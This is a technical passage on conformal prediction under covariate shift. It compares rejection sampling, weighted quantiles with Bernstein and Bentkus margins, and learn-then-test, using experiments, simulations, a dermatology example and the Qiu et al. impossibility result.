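The Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the surviving sample holds for any rule that assigns sets to inputs, as long as the rule is fixed before calibration. One such rule assigns each input the set containing only the classifier's predicted label, which misses the true label exactly when the classifier is wrong. The same calculation therefore gives an upper bound on the classifier's error rate on the target, using only the existing source labels.

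Suppose the dermatology classifier misdiagnoses 20 of the 100 images of black patients and 190 of the 1,900 images of white patients, so its source error is 10.5%. At the new clinic, where half the patients are in each group, its error is 15%. If the weights are known, rejection sampling leaves about 30 mistakes among 200 images, and the upper limit on the error at δ = 0.05 is just under 20%. With the intervals above, about 28 mistakes remain among 128 images, and the limit at δ/2 is about 30%.

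A hospital could use such a number to decide whether to deploy the classifier. If the limit is 30%, the true error may be lower, and more calibration data would bring the limit closer to it. If the hospital calculates limits for ten classifiers and deploys the best, it must divide δ by ten for the reported limit to hold. This calculation involves no threshold, so it does not need the argument about nested sets.

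*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an earlier, related bound on how far predicted probabilities are from the true frequencies under the target. The bound is the sum of a weighted source error and a term for the estimation error of the source-versus-target classifier. That term depends on the ideal classifier, which the user does not know. The interval method instead uses quantities that the user can compute, apart from the smoothness constant.

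### The DomainNet and ImageNet experiments

Park and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on two image collections. One of them, DomainNet, has 345 classes of objects in six styles, such as sketches, paintings and infographics. The source was a mixture of all six styles, and each target was a single style. The shift was therefore in the proportions of the styles, and every target image also had counterparts in the source.

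The source for the other two tests was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One target, ImageNet-C13, consisted of similar photographs with 13 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. The other, ImageNet-PGD, consisted of photographs with small changes computed to mislead a network. The target images had no exact counterparts in the source, so the researchers used learned features to make the source and target overlap.

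The experiments used a ResNet-101 network, trained separately for each shift on labeled source images and unlabeled target images. Training encouraged the network to produce similar features for source and target images. The calibration sets contained 50,000 images for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet. The experiments used α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the interval method used ten bins and κ = 0.001.

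The table compares this method with five alternatives. "Unadjusted" is the counting rule without correction. Weighted conformal prediction and the first version of rejection sampling use the weights from the source-versus-target classifier as they are. The second version of rejection sampling uses the average ratio in each bin, without an interval. Each entry gives the error rate on the target and the average number of labels per set, averaged over 100 random trials.

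| Target | Unadjusted | Weighted conformal | α/B rule | Rejection, classifier weights | Rejection, bin averages | Rejection, bin intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.3%, 10.7 | 9.4%, 10.6 | 9.4%, 10.8 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketch | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 2.0%, 141.7 | 9.7%, 28.2 | 10.5%, 26.1 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Painting | 15.9%, 15.4 | 11.3%, 30.0 | 2.5%, 125.4 | 9.6%, 37.7 | 10.3%, 34.5 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
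| Quickdraw | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 2.1%, 23.8 | 8.8%, 4.3 | 8.7%, 4.2 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Real | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.2 | 3.2%, 47.8 | 8.0%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.1 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
| Clipart | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 0%, 345 | 8.0%, 19.4 | 8.6%, 14.8 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infograph | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 0%, 345 | 8.5%, 202.6 | 10.7%, 177.4 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet-PGD | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 7.4%, 7.8 | 4.9%, 13.9 |
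| ImageNet-C13 | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0%, 1,000 | 0%, 1,000 | 9.5%, 15.9 | 6.1%, 35.8 |

The unadjusted rule and weighted conformal prediction both exceeded 10% on five targets: Sketch, Painting, Clipart, Infograph and ImageNet-C13. Rejection sampling with bin averages exceeded it on Sketch, Painting and Infograph. The interval method was the only one that stayed below 10% on every target without ever including all the labels.

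A valid set can carry little information, as on Infograph, where the classifier's single prediction was wrong for 71% of the images. The interval method's sets reached the guaranteed coverage but contained 216 of the 345 labels (63%) on average. Without a correction, the sets had 36 labels and missed the true one for more than a third of the images. Newer networks would probably give smaller sets, so the sizes in the table are of historical interest, but a valid calibration method must give large sets whenever the model is this inaccurate on the target distribution.

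With the true weights, weighted conformal prediction would have an average miscoverage of at most 10%, so its excess errors are evidence that the classifier's weights were wrong. Rejection sampling with the same weights kept miscoverage below 10% on every target, which suggests that its safety margin for δ = 10⁻⁵ was large enough to offset the error in the weights. This protection is accidental, since a larger calibration set would shrink the margin but not the error in the weights. On DomainNet, rejection sampling also gave smaller sets than the interval method every time.

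On ImageNet, the same procedure included all 1,000 labels in its prediction sets. Park and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated weights. A single very large weight would be enough to cause it. If the largest weight is 200 and the average is 1, rejection sampling keeps about 100 of the 20,000 images. At δ = 10⁻⁵, certifying a 10% error rate takes at least 110 images, even if the prediction sets contain the true label for every one. Grouping the weights into bins removes such extreme values.

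In the row without a shift, the intervals enlarged the sets from 10.5 to 17.0 labels, although there was nothing to correct. On ImageNet-PGD, the unadjusted rule also met the limit. A network trained on the source alone misclassified 99.97% of the altered photographs, and training that adapted the features reduced this to 28%, so the good coverage there is due mostly to the training rather than the weights.

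The table's averages cannot confirm the PAC guarantee, which concerns each calibration sample. Even 100 successful trials would be weak evidence that the guarantee holds at δ = 10⁻⁵, because a method that failed for 1% of calibration samples would still have a 37% chance of passing 100 independent trials.

A simulation with known weights isolates the effect of estimating them. The inputs had 2,048 independent normal coordinates. The first had a standard deviation of 5 in the source and 1 in the target, and the others did not change, so the largest true weight was 5. With 50,000 calibration examples and an error limit of α = 0.01, rejection sampling with the true weights kept the error within the limit. With weights estimated by a classifier, the error was close to zero, which means the prediction sets were much too large. The interval method brought the error closer to 1% without exceeding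 it.

### The smoothness constant and the bound B

The guarantee for estimated weights depends on the assumption that both densities are nearly constant within each bin. The number of bins needed for this grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space of 2,048 features would need too many bins to count the inputs in each. The researchers instead used ten bins based on the classifier's weights. Inputs with similar weights can have very different densities, so these bins do not obviously satisfy the assumption.

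The user cannot measure κ, because that would require estimating both densities in 2,048 dimensions, which the method was designed to avoid. Park and colleagues set it to 0.001 by hand. The error on their data also stayed below 10% at the other values they tried, including zero. They suggest that the adapted features made the results insensitive to κ. These results support the choice for those images but do not prove that the guarantee holds for another hospital or camera. Without some assumption, no finite number of unlabeled inputs can limit the coverage loss.

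Ten bins also limit the ratios that the method can represent. If each bin contains a tenth of the source inputs, its average ratio is at most 10, because the bin can contain at most all of the target inputs. The margins raise this limit only slightly for the sample sizes in the DomainNet experiment, so a true ratio of 50 would lie outside its interval, and κ = 0.001 would be too small to make up the difference. As with other errors in the weights, differences within a bin do not harm coverage if they are unrelated to the scores.

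Rejection sampling remains valid when the bound B is too large, but it discards more examples than necessary. If B is too small, the accepted examples do not follow the target distribution. With B = 5 in the dermatology example, the procedure keeps all 100 images of black patients and about 200 of white patients. Black patients then make up a third of the sample instead of half, so the prediction sets are too small if these patients have higher scores.

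Park and colleagues set B to the largest upper endpoint of the intervals, which is large enough when all the intervals are correct. But this value depends on the calibration inputs, while the proof for rejection sampling treats B as fixed in advance. They state a theorem for the estimated B without a separate proof. Computing B from additional unlabeled source inputs would fix this, since B would then be set before calibration begins, though it would still depend on κ. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* assumes throughout that B is known and notes that the largest weight in a sample is not a certified maximum.

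### Learned features where the inputs do not overlap

For ImageNet-C13 and ImageNet-PGD, the method also depends on the network's features, because the altered photographs hardly overlap with the originals as raw pixels, and the density ratio between them has no useful upper bound. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that when the source does not cover the target, it may be impossible to estimate a model's target error consistently without further assumptions. The method assumes that the label distribution given the features is the same in the source and the target, as does any method that uses a density ratio on learned features.

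Training the network to make source and target features look alike does not ensure this. Suppose both populations contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and training gives altered cats the features of unaltered dogs and altered dogs the features of unaltered cats. The feature distributions are then identical, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. The intervals are narrow and contain it, and the prediction sets miss few labels in the calibration set. Yet the sets for altered cats contain "dog" and leave out "cat", which a user would not notice without labels from the target.

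*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a construction with a similar failure even though covariate shift holds exactly. The two input distributions are close by a standard measure, but the best classifier for the source fails completely on the target. So small distances between unlabeled samples, including samples of features, are not evidence that labels carry over to the target.

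The labeled test images in the ImageNet experiments showed that the adapted features had not failed in this way often enough to push the error above 10%. A hospital with no confirmed diagnoses cannot run that test, but it could if doctors diagnosed a random sample of the new images. With 200 such diagnoses, it could also apply the counting rule to them directly, with the same 12 permitted misses as in the dermatology example and without weights, bins or a smoothness constant.

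## PAC guarantees from the weighted quantile itself

Weighted conformal prediction keeps every calibration example, whereas rejection sampling discards most of them. However, weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples. Even with the true weights, the coverage of the deployed rule varies around 1 − α depending on the calibration sample, so about half of all calibration samples give a rule with coverage below 1 − α. The preprint *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* reports that this share was between 48% and 53% in simulations with known weights.

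Rejection sampling reduces that share to δ, but two analysts with the same data get different prediction sets. The same preprint reports 300 repetitions of the rejection step on one calibration set of 5,000 examples, with weights of up to 21 and a 95% target. Coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and the intervals ranged from 16% narrower to 27% wider than those of a deterministic method on the same data. The random draws caused about as much variation as the choice of calibration sample.

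The deterministic method takes the weighted quantile at a level slightly above 1 − α. The difficulty is finding how much higher the level must be.

### The first bounds

Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, gave the first training-conditional bounds for weighted conformal prediction. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. On four public benchmark data sets from the UCI repository, they found that coverage strayed far from its 80% target more often with weighting under an artificial shift than with neither weights nor a shift.

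If no weight exceeds B, their main result for split conformal prediction is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miscoverage is at most

α + (√(2B log(4/δ)) + 2C) √(B/n).

C is a universal constant, the same for every problem. It enters because the proof controls the error of the weighted score distribution at all thresholds at once. Nobody has worked out its value, so although the formula shows that the excess miscoverage shrinks like 1/√n, a user cannot compute a safety margin from it. The margin would often be too large to be useful anyway. With n = 5,000, B = 21 and δ = 0.05, it is 88 percentage points even if C is zero.

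### Reducing the problem to one sum

A shorter argument in the September 2026 preprint avoids the constant. Let γ be the safety margin, so the user takes the weighted quantile at level β = 1 − α + γ. Let q be the true (1 − α)-quantile of the scores under the target distribution. The user doesn't know q, but it doesn't depend on the calibration sample.

1. Suppose that the miscoverage exceeds α. The threshold must then be below q.
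2. By the definition of the weighted quantile, the scores at or below the threshold hold at least a share β of the total calibration weight. The scores below q therefore hold at least that share too.
3. Multiplying by the total weight and moving everything to one side gives U₁ + … + Uₙ ≥ 0, where Uᵢ = w(Xᵢ)(1 − β) if Sᵢ is below q and Uᵢ = −w(Xᵢ)β otherwise.
4. The terms Uᵢ are independent and lie in an interval of length B. Weighted averages under P equal averages under Q, so the mean of Uᵢ is the target probability of a score below q, minus β. This is at most (1 − α) − β = −γ.
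5. Under-coverage therefore requires the average of n independent bounded terms to exceed its mean by at least γ.

A single concentration inequality, which limits how likely an average is to stray from its mean, now bounds the failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the length of the interval, gives exp(−2nγ²/B²). The bound doesn't have to cover all thresholds at once because only the fixed point q matters, just as the proof of the binomial counting rule relies on a fixed threshold t*. The total weight varies from sample to sample, but it needs no separate bound because step 3 includes it in the sum.

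In the example with n = 5,000 and B = 21, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 36 percentage points, which is still useless when α is 5%. The inequality allows for terms as spread out as the interval permits, but most weights in a typical shift are far below B. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the terms.

### The mean squared weight and the tail average

Two properties of the shift determine the variance. The first is the mean squared weight,

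K² = E_P[w(X)²] = E_Q[w(X)],

which is one plus the chi-squared divergence between target and source. The second is the tail average T, the average weight over the part of the target, of probability α, where the weights are largest. For α = 0.05, this is the average over the 5% of target inputs with the largest weights.

To see where they come from, ignore the small margin γ and set β = 1 − α. A covered example then contributes α²w² to the mean of U², and a missed one contributes (1 − α)²w². Averaging w² under P is the same as averaging w under Q, so

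E[U²] = α²K² + (1 − 2α) E_Q[w(X), counted only over missed examples].

Missed examples make up a fraction α of the target, but the user does not know which inputs they have. In the worst case they are the ones with the largest weights, and the last expectation is αT. This leads to the variance proxy

σ̄² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)αT,

an upper limit on the quantity σ² in the large-sample variance σ²/n of coverage. It lies between α(1 − α)K² and α(1 − α)B, and reaches the upper end only if every target input has weight B.

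For α of at most one half, the preprint derives the margin

γ = [Lb + √(L²b² + 8(n − ⅔L)Lσ̄²)] / [2(n − ⅔L)],

where L = log(1/δ) and b = 4αT + ⅔αB. In large samples this is close to √(2Lσ̄²/n). The user takes the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + γ, and the resulting rule has miscoverage of at most α for all but a fraction δ of calibration samples. If γ is α or more, the set must contain every label.

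The largest weight B remains only in b, multiplied by α, because a positive term Uᵢ is at most about αB. If a prediction set misses the label of a rare example with a very large weight, the sum can fall sharply, but that raises the threshold and makes the sets larger, so it poses no risk to the guarantee.

The threshold is the same for every new input and does not require that input's weight. The guarantee also holds for standard weighted conformal prediction at the raised level.

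### A rare subgroup

The preprint's rare subgroup shows how far the tail average can fall below B. The subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and has a weight of about 21. The target consists of 99% source population and 1% additional subgroup members, so the subgroup makes up 1.05% of the target.

With weights of 20.99 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere, the mean squared weight is

K² = 0.0105 × 20.99 + 0.9895 × 0.99 = 1.20.

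For α = 0.05, the tail average covers the whole subgroup and enough other inputs to make up 5% of the target, so

αT = 0.0105 × 20.99 + 0.0395 × 0.99 = 0.26,

and T is 5.2. The variance proxy is 0.0025 × 1.20 + 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.24. If every target input could have weight B, it would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 20.99 = 1.0.

With n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, L is 3.0 and b is 1.74. The margin is 1.74 percentage points, so the user takes the weighted quantile at the 96.74% level instead of 95%. The table compares this margin with those from the other bounds.

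| Bound, for n = 5,000 and α = δ = 0.05 | Margin |
|---|---|
| Pournaderi and Xiang, if C were zero | 88 points |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 36 points |
| Formula for γ with K² and T both replaced by B | 3.6 points |
| Formula for γ with the actual K² and T | 1.74 points |
| Formula for γ without a shift | 0.76 points |

The weighted quantile can therefore leave about 3.3% of the calibration weight above the threshold. Rejection sampling keeps about 238 of the 5,000 examples and permits 6 misses among them, or 2.5%, so it usually needs a higher threshold.

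A sharper concentration inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus compares the sum with a binomial variable. It reduces the margin by another 9% to 12% in the preprint's rare-event simulations.

### How much of the margin is necessary

The proxy σ̄² assumes that the model's largest errors fall exactly on the inputs with the largest weights. If weights and scores are unrelated, σ² is α(1 − α)K². In the rare-subgroup example, this is 0.057 instead of 0.24, so the standard deviation of coverage at n = 5,000 is about 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.69.

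The labeled calibration data contain information about which of these cases applies, because they include the scores of the heavily weighted examples. An estimate based on these data could shrink the margin, but there are few heavily weighted examples, and a guaranteed bound on the estimation error would again depend on B. The preprint leaves this problem open.

In very large samples, the largest weight stops mattering. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, the November 2026 preprint, proves that the errors of the weighted score distribution shrink like 1/√n if and only if K² is finite. If the mean of a normal input with variance 1 moves by μ, the weights are unbounded but K² is exp(μ²), or 2.7 for μ = 1. The corresponding margin for δ = 0.05 is 1.645σ/√n. In the rare-subgroup example, this is at most 1.1 points, compared with 1.74 from the formula for γ. However, the guarantee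 is only approximate at any given n.

Using Chebyshev's inequality in the argument above also gives a finite-sample bound that needs only K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miscoverage is at most α + K/√(nδ). Pournaderi and Xiang had a similar result, but with their unknown constant and a factor of 1/δ instead of 1/√δ (20 instead of 4.5 at δ = 0.05). In the rare-subgroup example at n = 5,000, the Chebyshev bound still exceeds α by 6.9 percentage points, so a user who knows B does much better with the Bernstein margin.

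### Importance-weighted learn-then-test

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) obtains a PAC guarantee in another way, using every calibration example. It extends learn-then-test, which treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For prediction sets, the method works as follows.

1. Fix a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, and start with the largest one.
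2. Give each calibration example the loss w(Xᵢ) if its score is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The mean of this loss under the source equals the miscoverage under the target.
3. Test the hypothesis that this mean exceeds α. If the test rejects the hypothesis at level δ, move on to the next smaller threshold.
4. Stop at the first threshold for which the test does not reject, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, the set contains every label.

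Each test can use the full δ. Miscoverage rises as the threshold falls, so the procedure can end at an invalid threshold only if it wrongly passes the first invalid one on the list. This happens with probability at most δ.

Any valid test for the mean of a variable between 0 and B can be used in step 3. Almeida and colleagues prefer one based on betting, which tracks the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. Its result depends on the order of the data. They also describe two tests based on concentration inequalities. One, the empirical Bernstein test, passes a threshold if

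R + s√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 7B log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) ≤ α,

where R is the mean and s the standard deviation of the losses on the calibration set. In the rare-subgroup example with n = 5,000, the last term alone is 3.6 points of the 5 allowed. With n = 2,000 it is 9 points, so no threshold can pass. The other test, called Hoeffding–Bentkus, usually does better.

The framework is more general than the weighted quantile because it allows losses other than miscoverage. On a synthetic fraud-detection task, Almeida and colleagues used it to limit the false positive rate while keeping false negatives low. On image classification, they used it to limit miscoverage while keeping the sets small. In both cases, they report less conservative results than rejection-sampling baselines gave. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a preprint, also bounds the weighted risk under covariate shift, and its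 bounds involve the sum of the squared weights.

### Failure rates and widths in simulations

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* compares the weighted quantile with rejection sampling and the two concentration-based learn-then-test procedures. The comparison uses five input variables, and the label noise varies with the one whose distribution shifts, as in the paper's simulation with estimated weights. The intervals are based on the absolute error of a linear regression.

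The table gives the increase in median interval width over the weighted quantile without a margin, for α = δ = 0.05. The unadjusted intervals serve only as a reference for size, because their coverage falls below the target for about half of the calibration samples. The margin for the weighted quantile comes from Bentkus's inequality, and the learn-then-test results use the Hoeffding–Bentkus version. The smooth shift exponentially tilts the density of one input. The normal shift tilts a truncated normal input, which gives a few inputs very large weights.

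| Shift | B | Tail average T | n | Weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 7.1% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Smooth | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 13.1% | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Rare subgroup | 21 | 5.2 | 2,000 | 19.2% | 36.8% | 56.6% |
| Rare subgroup | 21 | 5.2 | 5,000 | 10.4% | 18.4% | 27.0% |
| Rare subgroup | 21 | 5.2 | 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
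| Normal | 33 | 13 | 5,000 | 18.0% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
| Normal | 33 | 13 | 20,000 | 7.7% | 9.8% | 14.6% |

All three procedures kept the failure rate within 5%, up to simulation error. On smooth shifts with B up to 6, rejection sampling failed for 2.7% to 4.7% of calibration samples, and the weighted quantile failed for at most 1.2%. The weighted quantile's lower rate comes from being more cautious than necessary, which doesn't benefit a user who has already accepted a 5% failure rate. In the rare-subgroup design with n = 5,000, the smallest margin that would have kept failures to 5% widened the intervals by only 3.9%. However, that margin was chosen using the simulation results, so a user could not have known it.

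These results do not support Almeida and colleagues' finding that learn-then-test is less conservative than rejection sampling, but the comparison is inconclusive because it omits the betting test they prefer.

The α/B rule gave intervals 1.7 to 2.3 times the reference width in the rare-event designs whenever it was feasible. Applying the binomial counting rule to the unweighted source scores with α = 0.04 is also simple, and it did surprisingly well. This choice of α works in the rare-subgroup example because the total variation distance between source and target is only 1 percentage point, so a source miscoverage of at most 4% ensures a target miscoverage of at most 5%.

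This method widened the intervals by 11.7% at n = 2,000 and 9.2% at n = 5,000, less than any method in the table. At n = 20,000, it widened them by 7.2%, more than the 4.8% for the weighted quantile, because the 1-point allowance does not shrink as the calibration set grows. For the normal shift, the total variation distance is 38 points, so the method cannot be used.

### When rejection sampling gives smaller sets

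Rejection sampling shrinks the sample in proportion to B, but it can apply an exact binomial limit to the examples it keeps. The weighted quantile uses every example but relies on a concentration inequality, which is looser than the binomial limit. The preprint compares the two effects in large samples with uncapped weights. With the Bernstein margin and a small α, the weighted quantile needs the smaller margin if T is below about 0.45B at δ = 0.05, 0.59B at δ = 0.01 or 0.69B at δ = 0.001.

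In the rare-subgroup example, T/B is 0.25, which favours the weighted quantile. In the smooth shift, T/B is nearly 1, and rejection sampling gives narrower intervals. Rejection sampling also does better in the dermatology clinic, where half of the patients have the largest weight of 10, so T equals B. With 2,000 calibration images, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Bernstein margin is 5.4 points, so up to 4.6% of the calibration weight can lie above the threshold. Rejection sampling permits 12 misses among about 200 examples, or 6%.

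The preprint also tests the methods on four UCI data sets, with random-forest predictions and exponential tilts of one or two input variables. The target was 90% coverage with δ = 0.05, and each result uses 1,000 calibration samples. The researcher treated the data left after training as the population, so the weights and their averages were known exactly. The table again gives the increase in median width.

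| Data | n | B | T/B | Weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 3,000 | 57.6 | 0.53 | 44.4% | 47.3% | 75.3% |
| Abalone | 2,000 | 43.9 | 0.47 | 78.2% | 93.7% | 133.0% |
| Concrete strength | 500 | 7.1 | 0.89 | 49.6% | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Power plant output | 4,000 | 13.2 | 0.52 | 9.4% | 10.5% | 15.3% |

Without a margin, the weighted quantile failed for 48% to 53% of calibration samples. With its margin, it failed for at most 0.1%, compared with 2.4% to 4.1% for rejection sampling. With the simpler Bernstein margin, the weighted quantile gave wider intervals than rejection sampling on all four data sets, which agrees with the 0.45 rule. With a margin from Bentkus's inequality, it gave narrower intervals than rejection sampling on three of the four. When weaker tilts reduced B to 4, the two methods were within one percentage point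 of each other on every data set.

This ranking also depends on leaving the largest weights uncapped. When both methods capped the weights and allowed for the resulting bias, rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals on all four data sets under the original tilts. Rejection sampling therefore remains a strong choice for calibration sets of a few thousand examples and a moderately uneven shift, if random variation between analysts' results is acceptable.

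### Intervals for the weights

When the weights are estimated, the margin γ protects against an unlucky calibration sample but not against errors in the estimates. The interval method of Park and colleagues has a deterministic counterpart for the weighted quantile. It uses the same worst case, with the lower limit for each covered example and the upper limit for each missed one. For a threshold t, the worst-case share of weight at or below t is

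A(t) / (A(t) + M(t)),

where A(t) is the sum of the lower limits over examples with scores of at most t, and M(t) is the sum of the upper limits over the rest. The user takes the smallest t for which this share reaches 1 − α + γ.

The worst-case share is never larger than the share under the true weights, so the threshold is never lower than the one the true weights would give. The PAC guarantee still holds if γ is computed with the largest upper limit in place of B. As with rejection sampling, part of δ has to cover the chance that the intervals miss the true weights. The preprint's theorem requires the intervals to be computed from data outside the calibration set.

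Suppose the dermatology clinic gets the same intervals as before from separate inputs and uses the same threshold, with 5 misses among black patients and 38 among white patients. In the worst case, the missed images have a total weight of 5 × 14.1 + 38 × 0.57 = 92, and the covered ones have a total weight of 95 × 7.2 + 1,862 × 0.49 = 1,596. The share above the threshold is then 5.5%, compared with 3.5% under the true weights.

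Setting B, K² and T to 14.1 and allotting half of δ to the calibration sample gives a margin of 7.5 percentage points. Only 2.5% of the weight may then lie above the threshold, and this threshold leaves far more than that above it. Rejection sampling with the same intervals allows 5 misses among 120 surviving examples, or 4.2%, so the deterministic version would need even larger sets here.

A user can compute from the data a limit on how much the weight intervals raise the threshold. The user divides the total width of the calibration weights' intervals by the sum of their lower limits. The threshold computed with the intervals is no higher than the one from the true weights at a quantile level raised by twice this ratio. With a ratio of 1%, the increase in quantile level is at most 2 percentage points. In the dermatology example, the ratio is about 50%, so the limit is useless because it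 allows an increase of about 100 points.

### Estimating K² and the tail average

K² and T are population averages, so even a user who knows the weight of every input may not know them. The preprint estimates them from a separate unlabeled source sample and replaces each with an upper confidence limit. If these limits have a total failure probability of δ′, the margin γ must be computed with δ − δ′ to keep the overall failure probability at δ.

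The tail average is awkward to estimate because it depends on where the largest weights begin. For any cutoff s, however,

αT ≤ αs + E_P[w(X) × max(w(X) − s, 0)],

with equality when s is the weight that marks the edge of the top fraction α of the target. The user can therefore choose s on one half of the source sample and compute a confidence limit for a single average on the other half. A poor choice of s makes the margin larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

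The increase in interval width depends mainly on B. With B = 4 and 5,000 calibration examples, intervals based on 10,000 source inputs were 8.0% wider than the reference, compared with about 7.7% when K² and T were known. In the rare-subgroup design, half of a source sample of 10,000 contains 2.5 subgroup members on average, so the confidence limits are very loose. The table gives the increase in width for that design, with δ′ = 0.01 out of a total δ of 0.05.

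| Source inputs for estimating K² and T | n = 5,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.1% | 11.0% |
| 100,000 | 17.8% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| K² and T known | about 10% | about 5% |

Rejection sampling needs only B, and its intervals were 18% to 19% wider than the reference at n = 5,000 and about 7.5% wider at n = 20,000. The advantage of the weighted quantile thus disappears with 10,000 source inputs, and the two methods are about equal with 100,000. The number of inputs required grows roughly as B²/σ̄². A company with millions of stored images could meet this requirement, but a hospital with a few thousand could not. For a shift like this one, the hospital would do better with rejection sampling or the unweighted counting rule at α = 0.04.

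## Guarantees when the density ratio cannot be trusted

The PAC constructions described so far need the true weights, intervals that contain them, or at least an upper bound B on them. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Any method with a finite-sample PAC guarantee for every possible covariate shift produces almost useless prediction sets, even when no shift has occurred.

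### The impossibility result

Suppose that the inputs and labels are continuous and that nothing is known about the covariate shift except that every kind of target input can also occur under the source. If a method satisfies the PAC requirement with α and δ for all such pairs of P and Q, then for each pair and almost every label y,

Pr{ y ∈ C(X) } ≥ 1 − α − δ,

where X is a new target input and the probability also covers the data used to construct C.

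Because y can be any label, a method that predicts blood pressure with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would have to include values near one million in at least 85% of its sets. Qiu and colleagues note a similar result for discrete labels. With 1,000 classes, the sets would contain at least 850 labels on average.

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proved a version for marginal coverage. The lower limit on the probability of including each label is then 1 − α, and the expected length of the sets is infinite if the label can be any real number. A rule that ignores the input and outputs all labels with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, attains this limit. For a classifier, no method with the guarantee can therefore have smaller sets on average than this rule.

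The proof by Qiu and colleagues turns a prediction method into a statistical test.

1. A PAC method misses a new target label with probability at most a = α + δ. The miscoverage is at most α unless the sample is unlucky, which has probability at most δ.
2. Use the method to test whether covariate shift holds, given a new example with its label. If the example comes from the target, reject the assumption when the set misses the label. If it comes from the source, reject at random with probability a. When covariate shift does hold, this test rejects with probability at most a.
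3. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that such a test has no power when the inputs are continuous. If its false-alarm rate is at most a for every distribution that satisfies the assumption, it also rejects with probability at most a for every distribution that violates it.
4. Now let all target labels lie close to some value y, whatever the inputs are. By step 3, the sets still miss these labels with probability at most a. The method never sees target labels, so its sets are the same as they would be under covariate shift. They must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − a in that case too.

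The reason for step 3 is that a covariate shift can imitate any change in the labels. Suppose the label depends on decimal places of the input so far out that no sample could reveal the pattern. Each exact input then has the same label at both clinics, but the new clinic's inputs can differ in those decimal places and therefore have different labels. To the user, this looks as if the same images had received different diagnoses.

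Knowing the density ratio rules this out because it fixes how often each pattern of decimals occurs under the target. Park and colleagues' smoothness assumption has a similar effect, since a density that is nearly constant within each bin cannot depend on distant decimals. Their interval method is consistent with the impossibility result only because of this assumption.

A known bound B on the density ratio is also enough for a guarantee, since the α/B rule requires nothing else. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out because it covers all shifts, and no single B holds for all of them. As B increases, the rule's prediction sets approach the useless ones in that result. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1,000, the tolerated source miscoverage is 0.01%, and the user needs about 30,000 calibration examples before any threshold can pass.

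Another option is to settle for an asymptotic guarantee. For each fixed shift, coverage can approach its target as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all shifts.

### Combining the ratio with a model of the misses

Let μ_t(x) be the probability that the prediction set with threshold t misses the true label of input x, i.e. that the score exceeds t. Under covariate shift this function is the same in both populations, so there are two ways to write the target miscoverage:

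E_P[ w(X) × 1{S > t} ] = E_Q[ μ_t(X) ].

Here 1{S > t} is 1 if the score exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side requires the density ratio, while the right-hand side requires only μ_t, which the user can estimate by training a classifier on the labeled source data to predict whether the score exceeds t. But the classifier may be inaccurate where most of the target inputs lie.

A doubly robust method uses both estimates. It starts from the estimated miss probabilities μ̂_t of the target inputs, then corrects them with the weighted errors that the same model makes on labeled source examples:

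M(t) = E_Q[ μ̂_t(X) ] + E_P[ ŵ(X) × (1{S > t} − μ̂_t(X)) ].

To find the error of M(t), subtract the true miscoverage.

1. The first term of M(t) exceeds the true miscoverage by E_Q[μ̂_t − μ_t], which equals E_P[w × (μ̂_t − μ_t)].
2. Averaged over the labels at each input, the second term is E_P[ŵ × (μ_t − μ̂_t)].
3. Adding the two gives a total error of E_P[ (ŵ − w) × (μ_t − μ̂_t) ].

If either estimate is exact, the error is zero. If both are slightly wrong, the error is a product of two small numbers.

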